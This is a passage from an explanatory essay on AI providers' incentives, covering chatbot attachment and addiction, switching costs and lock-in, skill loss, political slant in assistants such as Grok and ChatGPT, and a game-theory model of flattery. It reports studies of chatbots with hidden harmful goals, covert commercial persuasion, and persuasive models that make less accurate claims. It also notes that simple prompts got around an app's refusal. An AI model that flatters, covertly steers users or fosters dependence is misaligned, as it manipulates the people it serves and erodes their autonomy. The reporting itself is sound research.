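Attachment can also help people. In *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, an episode of the Harvard Thinking podcast, De Freitas says that talking to a caring chatbot makes people less lonely, and that the loneliest benefit most. The relief is gone by the next day, but it comes back with each conversation over a week of use. The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed also valued being able to talk to a chatbot at hours when no therapist or friend was available, and most were filling a gap rather than replacing anyone.

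On the same podcast, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues that relief which wears off overnight and sends people back for more "suggests addictive technology". That pattern alone doesn't show addiction, since a painkiller also wears off, and a person with a bad back may take one every day without being addicted. The pattern would be more worrying if the loneliness grew worse with use, or if the chatbot displaced things that would have cured it. The trials so far leave both possibilities open. Epstein's point about incentives is stronger, because a company paid by the month earns more from a customer whose loneliness returns than from one who makes friends and cancels.

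The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that psychiatry has no diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Another review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reports that the World Health Organization's manual recognises gambling and gaming disorders, while the American manual recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming as a condition that needs more study. Researchers have mostly borrowed their criteria for problematic chatbot use from these disorders.

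Shen and colleagues think "addiction" is the right word. In 334 Reddit posts and comments, they found people who had lost control of their use, relapsed after quitting and neglected other parts of their lives, much as in recognised behavioural addictions. They describe three types, centred on role-play, companionship and endlessly pursuing questions. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour the comparison with addiction and suggest that intensive use could worsen psychosis in vulnerable people, though their viewpoint article doesn't test this.

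Shen and colleagues cite critics who reply that there is too little evidence of people suffering real consequences or struggling to function. The Reddit posts partly answer this, because some people report serious harm in them. But the researchers found these posts by searching for words like "addiction", so the posts are weak evidence of how common such harm is or whether a clinician would agree with the reports.

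Questionnaires can overstate dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. A measure that counts three-quarters of users as dependent probably includes a lot of ordinary reliance, such as that of someone who would be annoyed to lose a good spellchecker. But providers can profit from attachment that falls short of addiction, because a subscriber who would be sad to lose an AI companion may renew for years.

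## Why leaving an AI provider becomes costly

Leaving an AI assistant can be hard even for people who have no emotional attachment to it. New users can switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini and lose almost nothing. Switching gets harder as the assistant accumulates their history, gains access to their email and becomes part of their routine.

### How the costs build up

The most visible thing a user loses by leaving is the assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about them and uses in later conversations. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a "context flywheel" in which each conversation or uploaded file improves the answers, better answers bring more use, and more use brings more data. A rival has none of this data, so it may give worse answers at first even if its model is better. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several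 AI models, stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds" and teaching another model would take too much effort.

*The Memory Wars* (2025) asserts, without measuring it, that AI memory is the most powerful form of lock-in so far, ahead of business software such as Salesforce. A user could retype much of what an assistant knows about her, such as her allergy, her job and her children's names, in a few minutes. The record of a long project is harder to replace, and so are years of private conversation. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that leaving these behind will be difficult psychologically as well as practically.

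Agents make it harder to leave a provider. A user who wants an agent to manage her email and calendar has to give it access to each account, explain which messages matter and correct its mistakes. If she switched providers, she would have to start again. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, saves some of this work because a tool built for one assistant can also work with another. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), the protocol solves only part of the problem. Providers still have their own sign-in systems, model menus and interfaces, so leaving could become harder even while the price of using a model falls.

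Customers whose agents work through long histories also lose a discount when they switch providers. After processing a long text, a provider can store the result in a cache and charge much less to use that text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports tests in which researchers sent the same history to a provider that had cached it and to one that had not. With a history of 200,000 tokens, the first message to the new provider cost about 26 times as much as another message to the old one. But the new provider still charged 44% less than the old one did for processing the history from scratch. The customer loses only the discount, and the new provider can build its own cache after the first message.

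Companies build more around a model than individuals do. Staff write instructions for it, connect it to customer records and learn what it tends to get wrong. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so someone has to test everything again. Ramp, an American company that handles other companies' card payments and bills, still considers switching models far less trouble than replacing the software that holds a firm's customer or staff records. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) identifies Google and Microsoft as the providers with real lock-in, which sell their assistants together with office software that firms already use.

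*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will increasingly do the work of switching providers, such as converting data formats and testing connections. Lasting lock-in would then come only from data that a customer cannot export, or from other people who refuse to switch. If this is right, the technical work that has long tied companies to their software will become less of a barrier to leaving an AI provider, and the provider's stored memory of the customer will become more of one.

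Habit can keep people with an AI provider even without stored data. Someone who opens ChatGPT every morning without considering alternatives may stay even if switching would be free. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. People who mainly used Claude gave habit less weight as a reason for their choice than any other group did, but still rated it 3.3 out of 5.

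### What switching costs do to prices and quality

The economist Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory of switching costs, and his 2007 review with Joseph Farrell, *Coordination and lock-in*, covers later research. In the simplest version of the theory, companies compete hard for new customers and later charge more to those who cannot easily leave.

Suppose a user will need an AI assistant for two periods, serving her costs any provider $100 per period, and switching providers would cost her $60 in lost time and data. In the second period, a rival must charge at least $100 to avoid losing money, so switching would cost her at least $160. Her current provider can therefore charge her up to $160 and make a $60 profit. In the first period, before she has chosen, providers compete for that future profit until the price falls to $40, a $60 loss that offsets the later profit.

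| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost of serving her | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Price if leaving is free | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Price if leaving costs her $60 | $40 | $160 | $200 |

She pays $200 either way, so switching costs do not always make users worse off. But they can keep her from moving to a rival whose service becomes $50 better in the second period. She also pays more than $200 in total if too few companies compete for her at the start, because the first price then stays above $40 while the second still rises to $160.

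The $160 figure holds only if the provider can charge existing customers more than new ones. AI companies publish one price for each consumer plan, and a plan at $160 would attract no new customers. This keeps the price down while many people are still choosing their first assistant. The effect weakens as fewer potential new customers remain, which may already be happening among American businesses. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, 55.9% of the companies in its data paid for AI in September 2026, up only 0.6 percentage points in a month, and growth will now have to come mainly from heavier use.

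A provider can also keep its price at $100 and let its answers get worse. Suppose a rival charges $100 for answers worth $200 to a user, and switching would cost her another $60. She would end up $40 ahead if she switched. She would do just as well by staying if her current provider's answers were worth $140, so the provider can let its answers become up to $60 worse than its rival's without losing her. This is harder to notice than a price increase, because prices are public and the quality of answers is hard to see.

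This gap shrinks if she looks further ahead. She pays the $60 once, but she would benefit from better answers in every period. If she expected to use an assistant for ten more periods, a gap of more than $6 a period would make moving worthwhile. Real users may tolerate a larger gap, because people often put off a tedious afternoon's work when the benefits come slowly.

Lock-in matters most for mistakes that users notice. A user who catches her assistant getting a tax rule wrong might leave, but the difficulty of switching may stop her. If she can't tell that its advice about her marriage is poor, that advice won't drive her away even if switching is easy. Lock-in therefore weakens the pressure for accuracy on subjects where users can recognize mistakes.

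Free and loss-making plans resemble the $40 price in the example, but there are other good explanations for them. Companies spend heavily on developing future models, an extra user costs little when chips are idle, and a free user may later subscribe or click on an ad. The theory also predicts that providers will eventually charge settled customers more, but there is little sign of this yet. Ramp's October letter describes falling prices for the most capable models. It also reports that businesses told Ramp's lead economist that customers have the stronger negotiating position in contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers may still raise prices later, but today's losses don't show that they will.

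### What users can take with them

AI providers have done more to help users switch to their products than to help them leave, as one would expect from their incentives. On March 2, 2026, Anthropic opened Claude's memory import to free users, hoping to win customers from ChatGPT and Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). The user gives her old assistant a prompt written by Anthropic that asks for everything it has stored about her, then pastes the reply into Claude. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises that this takes less than a minute.

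Anthropic's help page, *Import and export your memory from Claude*, describes imports as experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, because Anthropic designed its memory for work topics. A woman who talked to ChatGPT mainly about her health and family could lose the notes she cares about most unless she adds them by hand. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new prompt forces ChatGPT to reveal everything it knows about you* points out that the transfer also leaves out the custom assistants people build, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gems. The old assistant's notes may also have gaps and errors, and the errors transfer to Claude.

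Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how users can import a memory summary and also their full chat history, then continue old conversations in Gemini. In April 2026 the feature was open only to adults with personal accounts, and it was unavailable in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Users who upload their history give Google a copy of their conversations with the other provider, and Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models.

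According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take up to seven days to arrive, the download link expires after 24 hours, and users in Business and Enterprise workspaces cannot export from their settings. Other companies offer tools that work around some of these limits. Tom's Guide's *I moved my ChatGPT context to Claude* describes how a journalist used one, SkillSync, to move a conversation of about 20 messages. Claude continued in the tone and format she had set, but she would have had to upload any attached files again.

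| Tool | What it moves | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's memory import | A written list of the old assistant's notes | The conversations, custom assistants, and possibly personal details unrelated to work |
| Gemini's import | A memory summary and the full chat history | Varies with what the old provider's export contains |
| ChatGPT's export, uploaded to another ChatGPT account | Old chats, as reference material for one conversation | Memories, custom instructions and GPTs |
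| SkillSync | Whole conversations, with their formatting | Attached files |

Tom's Guide's *Your ChatGPT history is worth saving* describes the limits on ChatGPT's export. Someone who switches to a new ChatGPT account would face them even though she is staying with the same company.

Users may also not want to move everything. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes Selective Memory, a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. It runs on the user's own computer and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health or money, so that users can decide what to remove before uploading their conversations elsewhere. Installing it takes some technical skill, and users have to review conversations one at a time.

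It would be simpler for one provider to send the data directly to another. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that works on moving personal data between services, reports in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that European data-protection law calls for such transfers but companies have mostly not built them. The group worries that AI companies will go back to trapping users through their data once doing so is profitable enough.

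An exported file cannot transfer a user's habits, an agent's permissions or a team's experience with a model. A transcript also cannot replace a companion that someone is attached to, so Namvarpour and colleagues want companion apps to offer emotional as well as technical support for leaving.

### How much people switch

Many consumers try several assistants, but fewer rely on more than one. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant. About 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task, a form of *multi-homing* (using competing assistants side by side). ChatGPT led Gemini by much more as a main assistant (58% to 25%) than in use over the previous month (86% to 77%). Either habit or a real preference for ChatGPT would produce this pattern, and the survey cannot separate the two.

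Multi-homing, or using more than one assistant, makes it easier to leave a provider because the user has already set up a second assistant and knows what it is good at. But it can also split her history between assistants, so that she becomes tied to one for work and another for everything else.

Business customers replace models quickly. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz (2026) estimates that a typical AI model keeps from under 10% to about 40% of its customers after five months, compared with roughly 90% for business software. But a customer who drops a model may stay with the company by moving to its next release. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 66% of business teams upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider in the past year, while only 11% changed provider.

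Even so, by the same account, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% to 40% between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. This was possible because companies tend to add providers rather than replace them.

Ramp's payment data fit this explanation. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their business customers a month in January 2026. At that rate, 39% would leave within a year, although some of them may stop using AI altogether. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and 16% of all businesses in the data paid both, up from 8% a year earlier. By September, at least 28% must have paid both, since 43.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and only 55.9% paid for any AI.

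This seems to conflict with Ramp's report in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. But Ramp's adoption figures for April imply that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers still paid OpenAI, so not all of the 43% can have dropped OpenAI. Some may have come from smaller vendors, or moved most of their work to Anthropic and kept the old subscription.

Ramp's index would miss that second kind of switching. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* explains that the index counts which companies pay a provider, not how much they use it, and that it covers mostly American firms. A company that pays both providers can shift nearly all its spending to one without cancelling the other, and the earlier OpenRouter figures suggest that many did so in 2026.

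For businesses, lock-in looks weak for now, especially among the largest spenders. Ramp found that 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and these firms can afford the staff to keep several models working. There is much less evidence about individuals. In 2025, Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* reported no significant lock-in among consumers but predicted that switching would become less attractive as assistants grew more personal. No published study has followed the same consumers long enough to test this.

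### Losing the ability to do without

A user can also lose the skill to do a task herself, or never gain it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, with a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld the answers, or with only their books and notes. The pupils then sat an exam without help.

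During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books alone, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI. The ordinary chatbot's users had little reason to stop using it, since it had raised their practice scores and they did not think they had learned less.

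Adults can also learn less when they use AI at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who did the research at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the group that had the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

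The widest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers need this skill to catch an assistant's mistakes, so the more they rely on an assistant, the worse they may become at judging its answers. How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who left the coding to it mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations scored 65% or more. But participants chose how to use it, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

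Both studies measured what people failed to learn within a short time. They do not show whether experienced people lose skills they already have, or how quickly anyone could catch up after they stopped using AI. The tutoring chatbot shows that a provider can avoid much of the damage by making its assistant less convenient.

Lacking a skill makes people dependent on AI in general rather than on one provider. A programmer who never learned the library can ask Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini about it, so not knowing it doesn't add to the $60 cost of leaving her provider. Competition between providers still limits what each can charge her. But if they all raised their prices together, she would be worse off for not knowing the library, because she couldn't do the work herself instead.

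Lack of skill can tie a user to one provider when it combines with other obstacles to switching. Suppose an AI agent has written most of a firm's code over the past year and holds the only record of why it works as it does. A programmer who understood the code could explain it to a new assistant in a day. A programmer who does not understand it needs the old agent's record, and if she cannot export that record, she cannot easily leave.

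## Why a provider might want users to hold particular beliefs

An assistant that people trust and would find hard to leave can also influence their opinions. This often happens without anyone planning it, because flattery alone can strengthen the views users already hold.

Princeton researchers found a little of this unplanned influence in ChatGPT. About a week after the November 2026 US midterm elections, 167 people in five closely contested states installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. AI judges from Anthropic and OpenAI rated the slant of every answer. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that memory changed the answers by more than ChatGPT's usual variation between attempts. The answers shifted towards the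 user's own party by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance. The same team's audit before the election had found clearer evidence of this shift.

An assistant can also give all its users the same slant without anyone intending it, because models pick up opinions from their training text and from the people who rate their answers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. Models from different parts of the world differed in how favourably they described these figures, and American models also differed from one another.

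In October 2026 the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. OpenAI has little reason to want this, since the Republican administration buys AI and has threatened companies whose products it considers left-wing. This preference probably comes from training, because the model still chose the Democrat in 24 of 30 races when it could not search the web. OpenAI objects that the researchers used its developer service and told the model not to hedge. The ChatGPT app refused the same request, but simple prompts got around this.

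### Owners with political views

A provider's motive is easiest to establish when its owner states it publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) makes the assistant Grok, which is built into Musk's social network X. When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

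The New York Times then tested whether the shift went beyond one answer. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and recreated earlier versions of Grok by restoring its old system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*). According to FlowingData (2025), by July 11, 2025, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

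Musk could therefore change Grok quickly and easily, but not precisely. One new instruction was to assume that some media information is biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, told a user around that time that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Yet *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that the context Grok added to X posts about abortion leaned in favour of abortion, even though Musk complains that Grok is too "woke".

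Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers in the Convovo study. Without web search, it named nobody in 27 of 30 races and a Democrat in the other three, so its preference seems to depend on what it searches for and which sites it reads. Each request also carried about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers could not see or remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*. That text may or may not contain political instructions.

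Musk's politics may also help market Grok. An xAI spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. People who choose Grok for that reason know roughly what to expect from it.

### Governments that license, buy and threaten

In China, a company needs the state's approval before it can offer an assistant to the public. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each model every question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused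 more than 3%.

Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu think only part of the gap arises because Chinese models learn from a censored internet and so may know less. Asking in English instead of Chinese made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, and the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, dates from before the rules took effect, although its academic origins may also explain its openness. The comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. But *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek with 646 sensitive prompts,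 found that DeepSeek's developer service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which looks more like a filter than a gap in knowledge.

A Chinese provider doesn't need to care what its users believe about Liu Xiaobo. It only needs to keep its permission to operate.

The American government has mostly used its purchasing power. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes President Trump's July 2025 order that federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to write these principles into their purchasing rules. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The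 rules exempt national security systems, and they allow partisan judgements that the user asked for or can readily see.

As written, these terms reward accuracy, but the government decides what counts as neutral. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). But Axios also observes that the guidance itself reads much like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts.

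On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed that companies which steer their chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be deceiving customers. Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* explains that a case against a company would depend on what it had promised, such as neutrality, rather than on every slanted answer. Opponents call the proposal unconstitutional regulation of speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI 'Ideological Bias' Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026).

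The New Republic's opinion piece *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* argues that the government now has the means to control what chatbots say. It points out that the administration cut off Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's demands, and gave its cheapest purchasing deal to the maker of Grok. It also cites Meta's claim in April 2025 that the big models all lean left. Meta may have been trying to please the administration, but later tests by The Washington Post also found that most chatbots lean left, so Meta may have been describing a real fault.

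The pressure on American companies is well documented, but it is unclear how much it has changed their assistants. GPT-6.1 Sol still overwhelmingly preferred Democrats more than a year after the order, which suggests that OpenAI either hasn't tried to remove the lean from the underlying model or hasn't succeeded.

### Commercial partners and the industry's own reputation

OpenAI has promised to keep advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers, but its publishing partners supply material for them. In the Convovo study, ChatGPT often drew on the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, which all have content partnerships with OpenAI. It also relied heavily on Wikipedia, and any assistant might use sources this large, so any favourable treatment of partners is conjecture.

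Still, a provider has a lot of control over which sources people see. In 78% of its answers to people seeking voting advice before the midterms, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built in. When the Princeton team repeated its study a week after the election, ChatGPT never cited Democracy Works. It also named a better-matching candidate in 5.5% of such answers, up from 0.3%. Directing voters to an official source was responsible, but a provider could use the same control to favour a partner.

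AI companies also have a stake in what the public thinks of AI. Leading the Future, a political committee that Greg Brockman has funded, is a $100 million operation with industry backing, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*. An assistant could serve the same interest more cheaply. If a user asked whether developers should be liable for harm their models cause, it could explain in detail how liability could slow innovation and only briefly mention the people harmed.

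The idea that any provider does this is conjecture. It would be difficult to detect by comparing assistants, because most providers would benefit from the same slant. A better test would check whether the assistants leave out arguments that independent experts with differing views on regulation consider important.

### How far a conversation can move people

These motives matter only if assistants can change what users believe. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100, discussed it with a model told to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved ratings about 9 points further than in a control group. In a follow-up study with GPT-4o,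 between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers then examined what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (openly available models) | 2.3 |
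| Choosing each reply with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

The reward model works much like the one in RLHF, but predicts changes of opinion instead of approval. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations, had the chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Such training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and telling them to use facts made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade.

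More persuasive models were often less accurate. When told to argue with facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. The researchers could not see how OpenAI had trained either version. But OpenAI was selling a general assistant, so it may have made GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate unintentionally.

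The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, with each extra one adding about 0.3 points. A provider that wanted to influence opinion might therefore be able to do it by selecting true facts, without lying.

The researchers paid the participants in these experiments, who knew they were discussing politics. Few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* makes this point about campaigns, which would have to lure voters to their bots. A provider already has users, although most of them want answers rather than debates.

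### Whether people notice

People have to suspect a hidden slant to resist it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

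| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

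The warning and labels made no statistically clear difference to what people chose. But having to hide its intent reduced the chatbot's advantage over the search engine by about half. A provider worried about exposure would similarly have to steer users less forcefully.

Most people care less about which novel to read than about politics or their own lives. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied conversations closer to everyday advice. They had 1,035 people discuss a practical problem, such as money or a relationship, with GPT-4o. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as encouraging emotional reliance, steering people towards spending or promoting one worldview. Others had a hidden goal that served the user.

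Chatbots with harmful hidden goals moved people's beliefs about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction, while those with beneficial goals produced almost no movement. The researchers suggest this is because people already held many of the beliefs that the beneficial versions encouraged. Across both kinds of goal, the average shift was 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 when the chatbot had no hidden goal, a small effect relative to how much individuals varied. Each person had only one conversation, so the experiment didn't test whether repeated nudges would add up.

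People can miss an AI's influence even when they write some of the words themselves. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an AI suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased. The published version covered questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

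Disclosure may work better for opinions than for shopping. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot changed people's views on policy less when they knew beforehand that it was meant to persuade them. But a provider with a hidden aim is unlikely to disclose it.

### How an assistant differs from a newspaper

Newspaper owners have always had political views, and readers cope by learning which way each paper leans. All of a paper's readers see the same front page, so a rival or an annoyed reader can point to a slanted headline. But only one person sees an assistant's answer, and the next person who asks will get different wording and perhaps different facts.

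Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor the hidden-goals experiment found that giving a model personal information made it much more persuasive. Tailoring answers to the user may matter more because it makes a slant harder to prove. A provider can attribute any odd answer to the user's history. The Princeton team needed volunteers' accounts, and four copies of every question, to separate the effect of memory from chance.

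An assistant can also respond to what a user says. In Hackenburg's experiments, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. People expect less bias from a chatbot than from a person. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they think it is better informed and less intent on persuading them.

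A small slant could also spread beyond the people who use the assistant. In simulations from the study of Grok's abortion answers, users influenced one another on a social network, and average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's initial bias. The effect was weaker when the simulated users were more stubborn.

However, an assistant is easier to investigate than a newspaper in one respect, because Convovo could ask two models how they would cover 500 elections, and nobody can ask an editor that. Such tests work best on the developer versions, which may behave differently from the apps most people use.

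### Why a provider might prefer neutral answers

Providers have a strong commercial reason to stay neutral. Suppose a country has 100 million users, split evenly between two parties, and a neutral assistant keeps 80% of each group. A slanted one might keep 85% of one group and 65% of the other, leaving the provider with 75 million users instead of 80 million. Businesses have even less reason to want a partisan assistant, because their own customers come from both parties. Rivals with opposite slants may also partly offset each other's influence.

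Providers often behave as if they accept this argument. The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses, without the political system prompts, gave neutral answers, according to The Decoder. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined at first to endorse candidates. In The Washington Post's tests, Google's Gemini balanced liberal and conservative positions in 90% of its replies, according to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*. OpenAI says that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias, but that is its own measure, and most conversations aren't about politics.

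A small provider, however, may gain users by taking a political side. If it has 2 million users in the same country, and a strong slant would attract just 5% of one party's supporters, its total would rise to 2.5 million. Neutrality also isn't good for business in every market. An assistant that answered candidly about Liu Xiaobo would improve its reputation in Europe but could lose its licence in China.

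The larger weakness is that customers can punish a slant only if they notice it. Journalists and researchers can expose slants that customers miss, as they did with Grok, and a provider that had promised neutrality would then lose trust across all its products. That risk probably deters large, deliberate distortions more than small ones, which look much like ordinary errors.

There is also evidence that talking to an AI often improves people's beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, largely by answering people's claims with facts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt et al., 2026) found, in a preregistered experiment with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals, that chatbots shifted opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which citizens study an issue and discuss it before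 answering. These citizens are better informed than most people but are not experts. Other early work suggests that hearing opposing views from a chatbot may reduce hostility towards the other side.

These results are more encouraging about assistants with no cause to promote than about assistants whose providers have given them one. In 2026 Costello and a larger group reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories, so a provider that wanted to mislead its users could use the same ability.

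## How competition can push every provider toward flattery and dependence

A provider that doesn't want to mislead anyone may still flatter its users if it expects to lose them to a rival that flatters them. Economists describe such situations as games, in which each company's best choice depends on what its rivals do.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies have 50 users each, and each must decide whether its assistant will be accurate or flattering. If only one flatters, it wins 10 users from the other. Flattery also damages a company's reputation, through bad press or nervous business customers, which is as bad for the company as losing 5 users.

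If both companies stay accurate, each keeps 50. If only one flatters, it ends up with 50 + 10 − 5 = 55 and its rival with 40. If both flatter, neither wins users from the other, but both still damage their reputations, so each ends up with 45.

Flattering gets a company 55 instead of 50 if its rival stays accurate, and 45 instead of 40 if its rival flatters. So both companies flatter and get 45 each, though they would get 50 each if both stayed accurate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the same whether or not a company's chief executive prefers accuracy.

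Flattery benefits a company only if the users it wins are worth more than the reputation it loses. If the reputation loss is 12 instead of 5, a company that flatters gets 48 against an accurate rival and 38 against a flattering one. Each is 2 less than it would get by staying accurate, so both companies stay accurate.

| What the company does (invented figures) | Its result if the rival stays accurate | Its result if the rival flatters |
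|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 50 | 40 |
| Flatters, at a reputation cost of 5 | 55 | 45 |
| Flatters, at a reputation cost of 12 | 48 | 38 |
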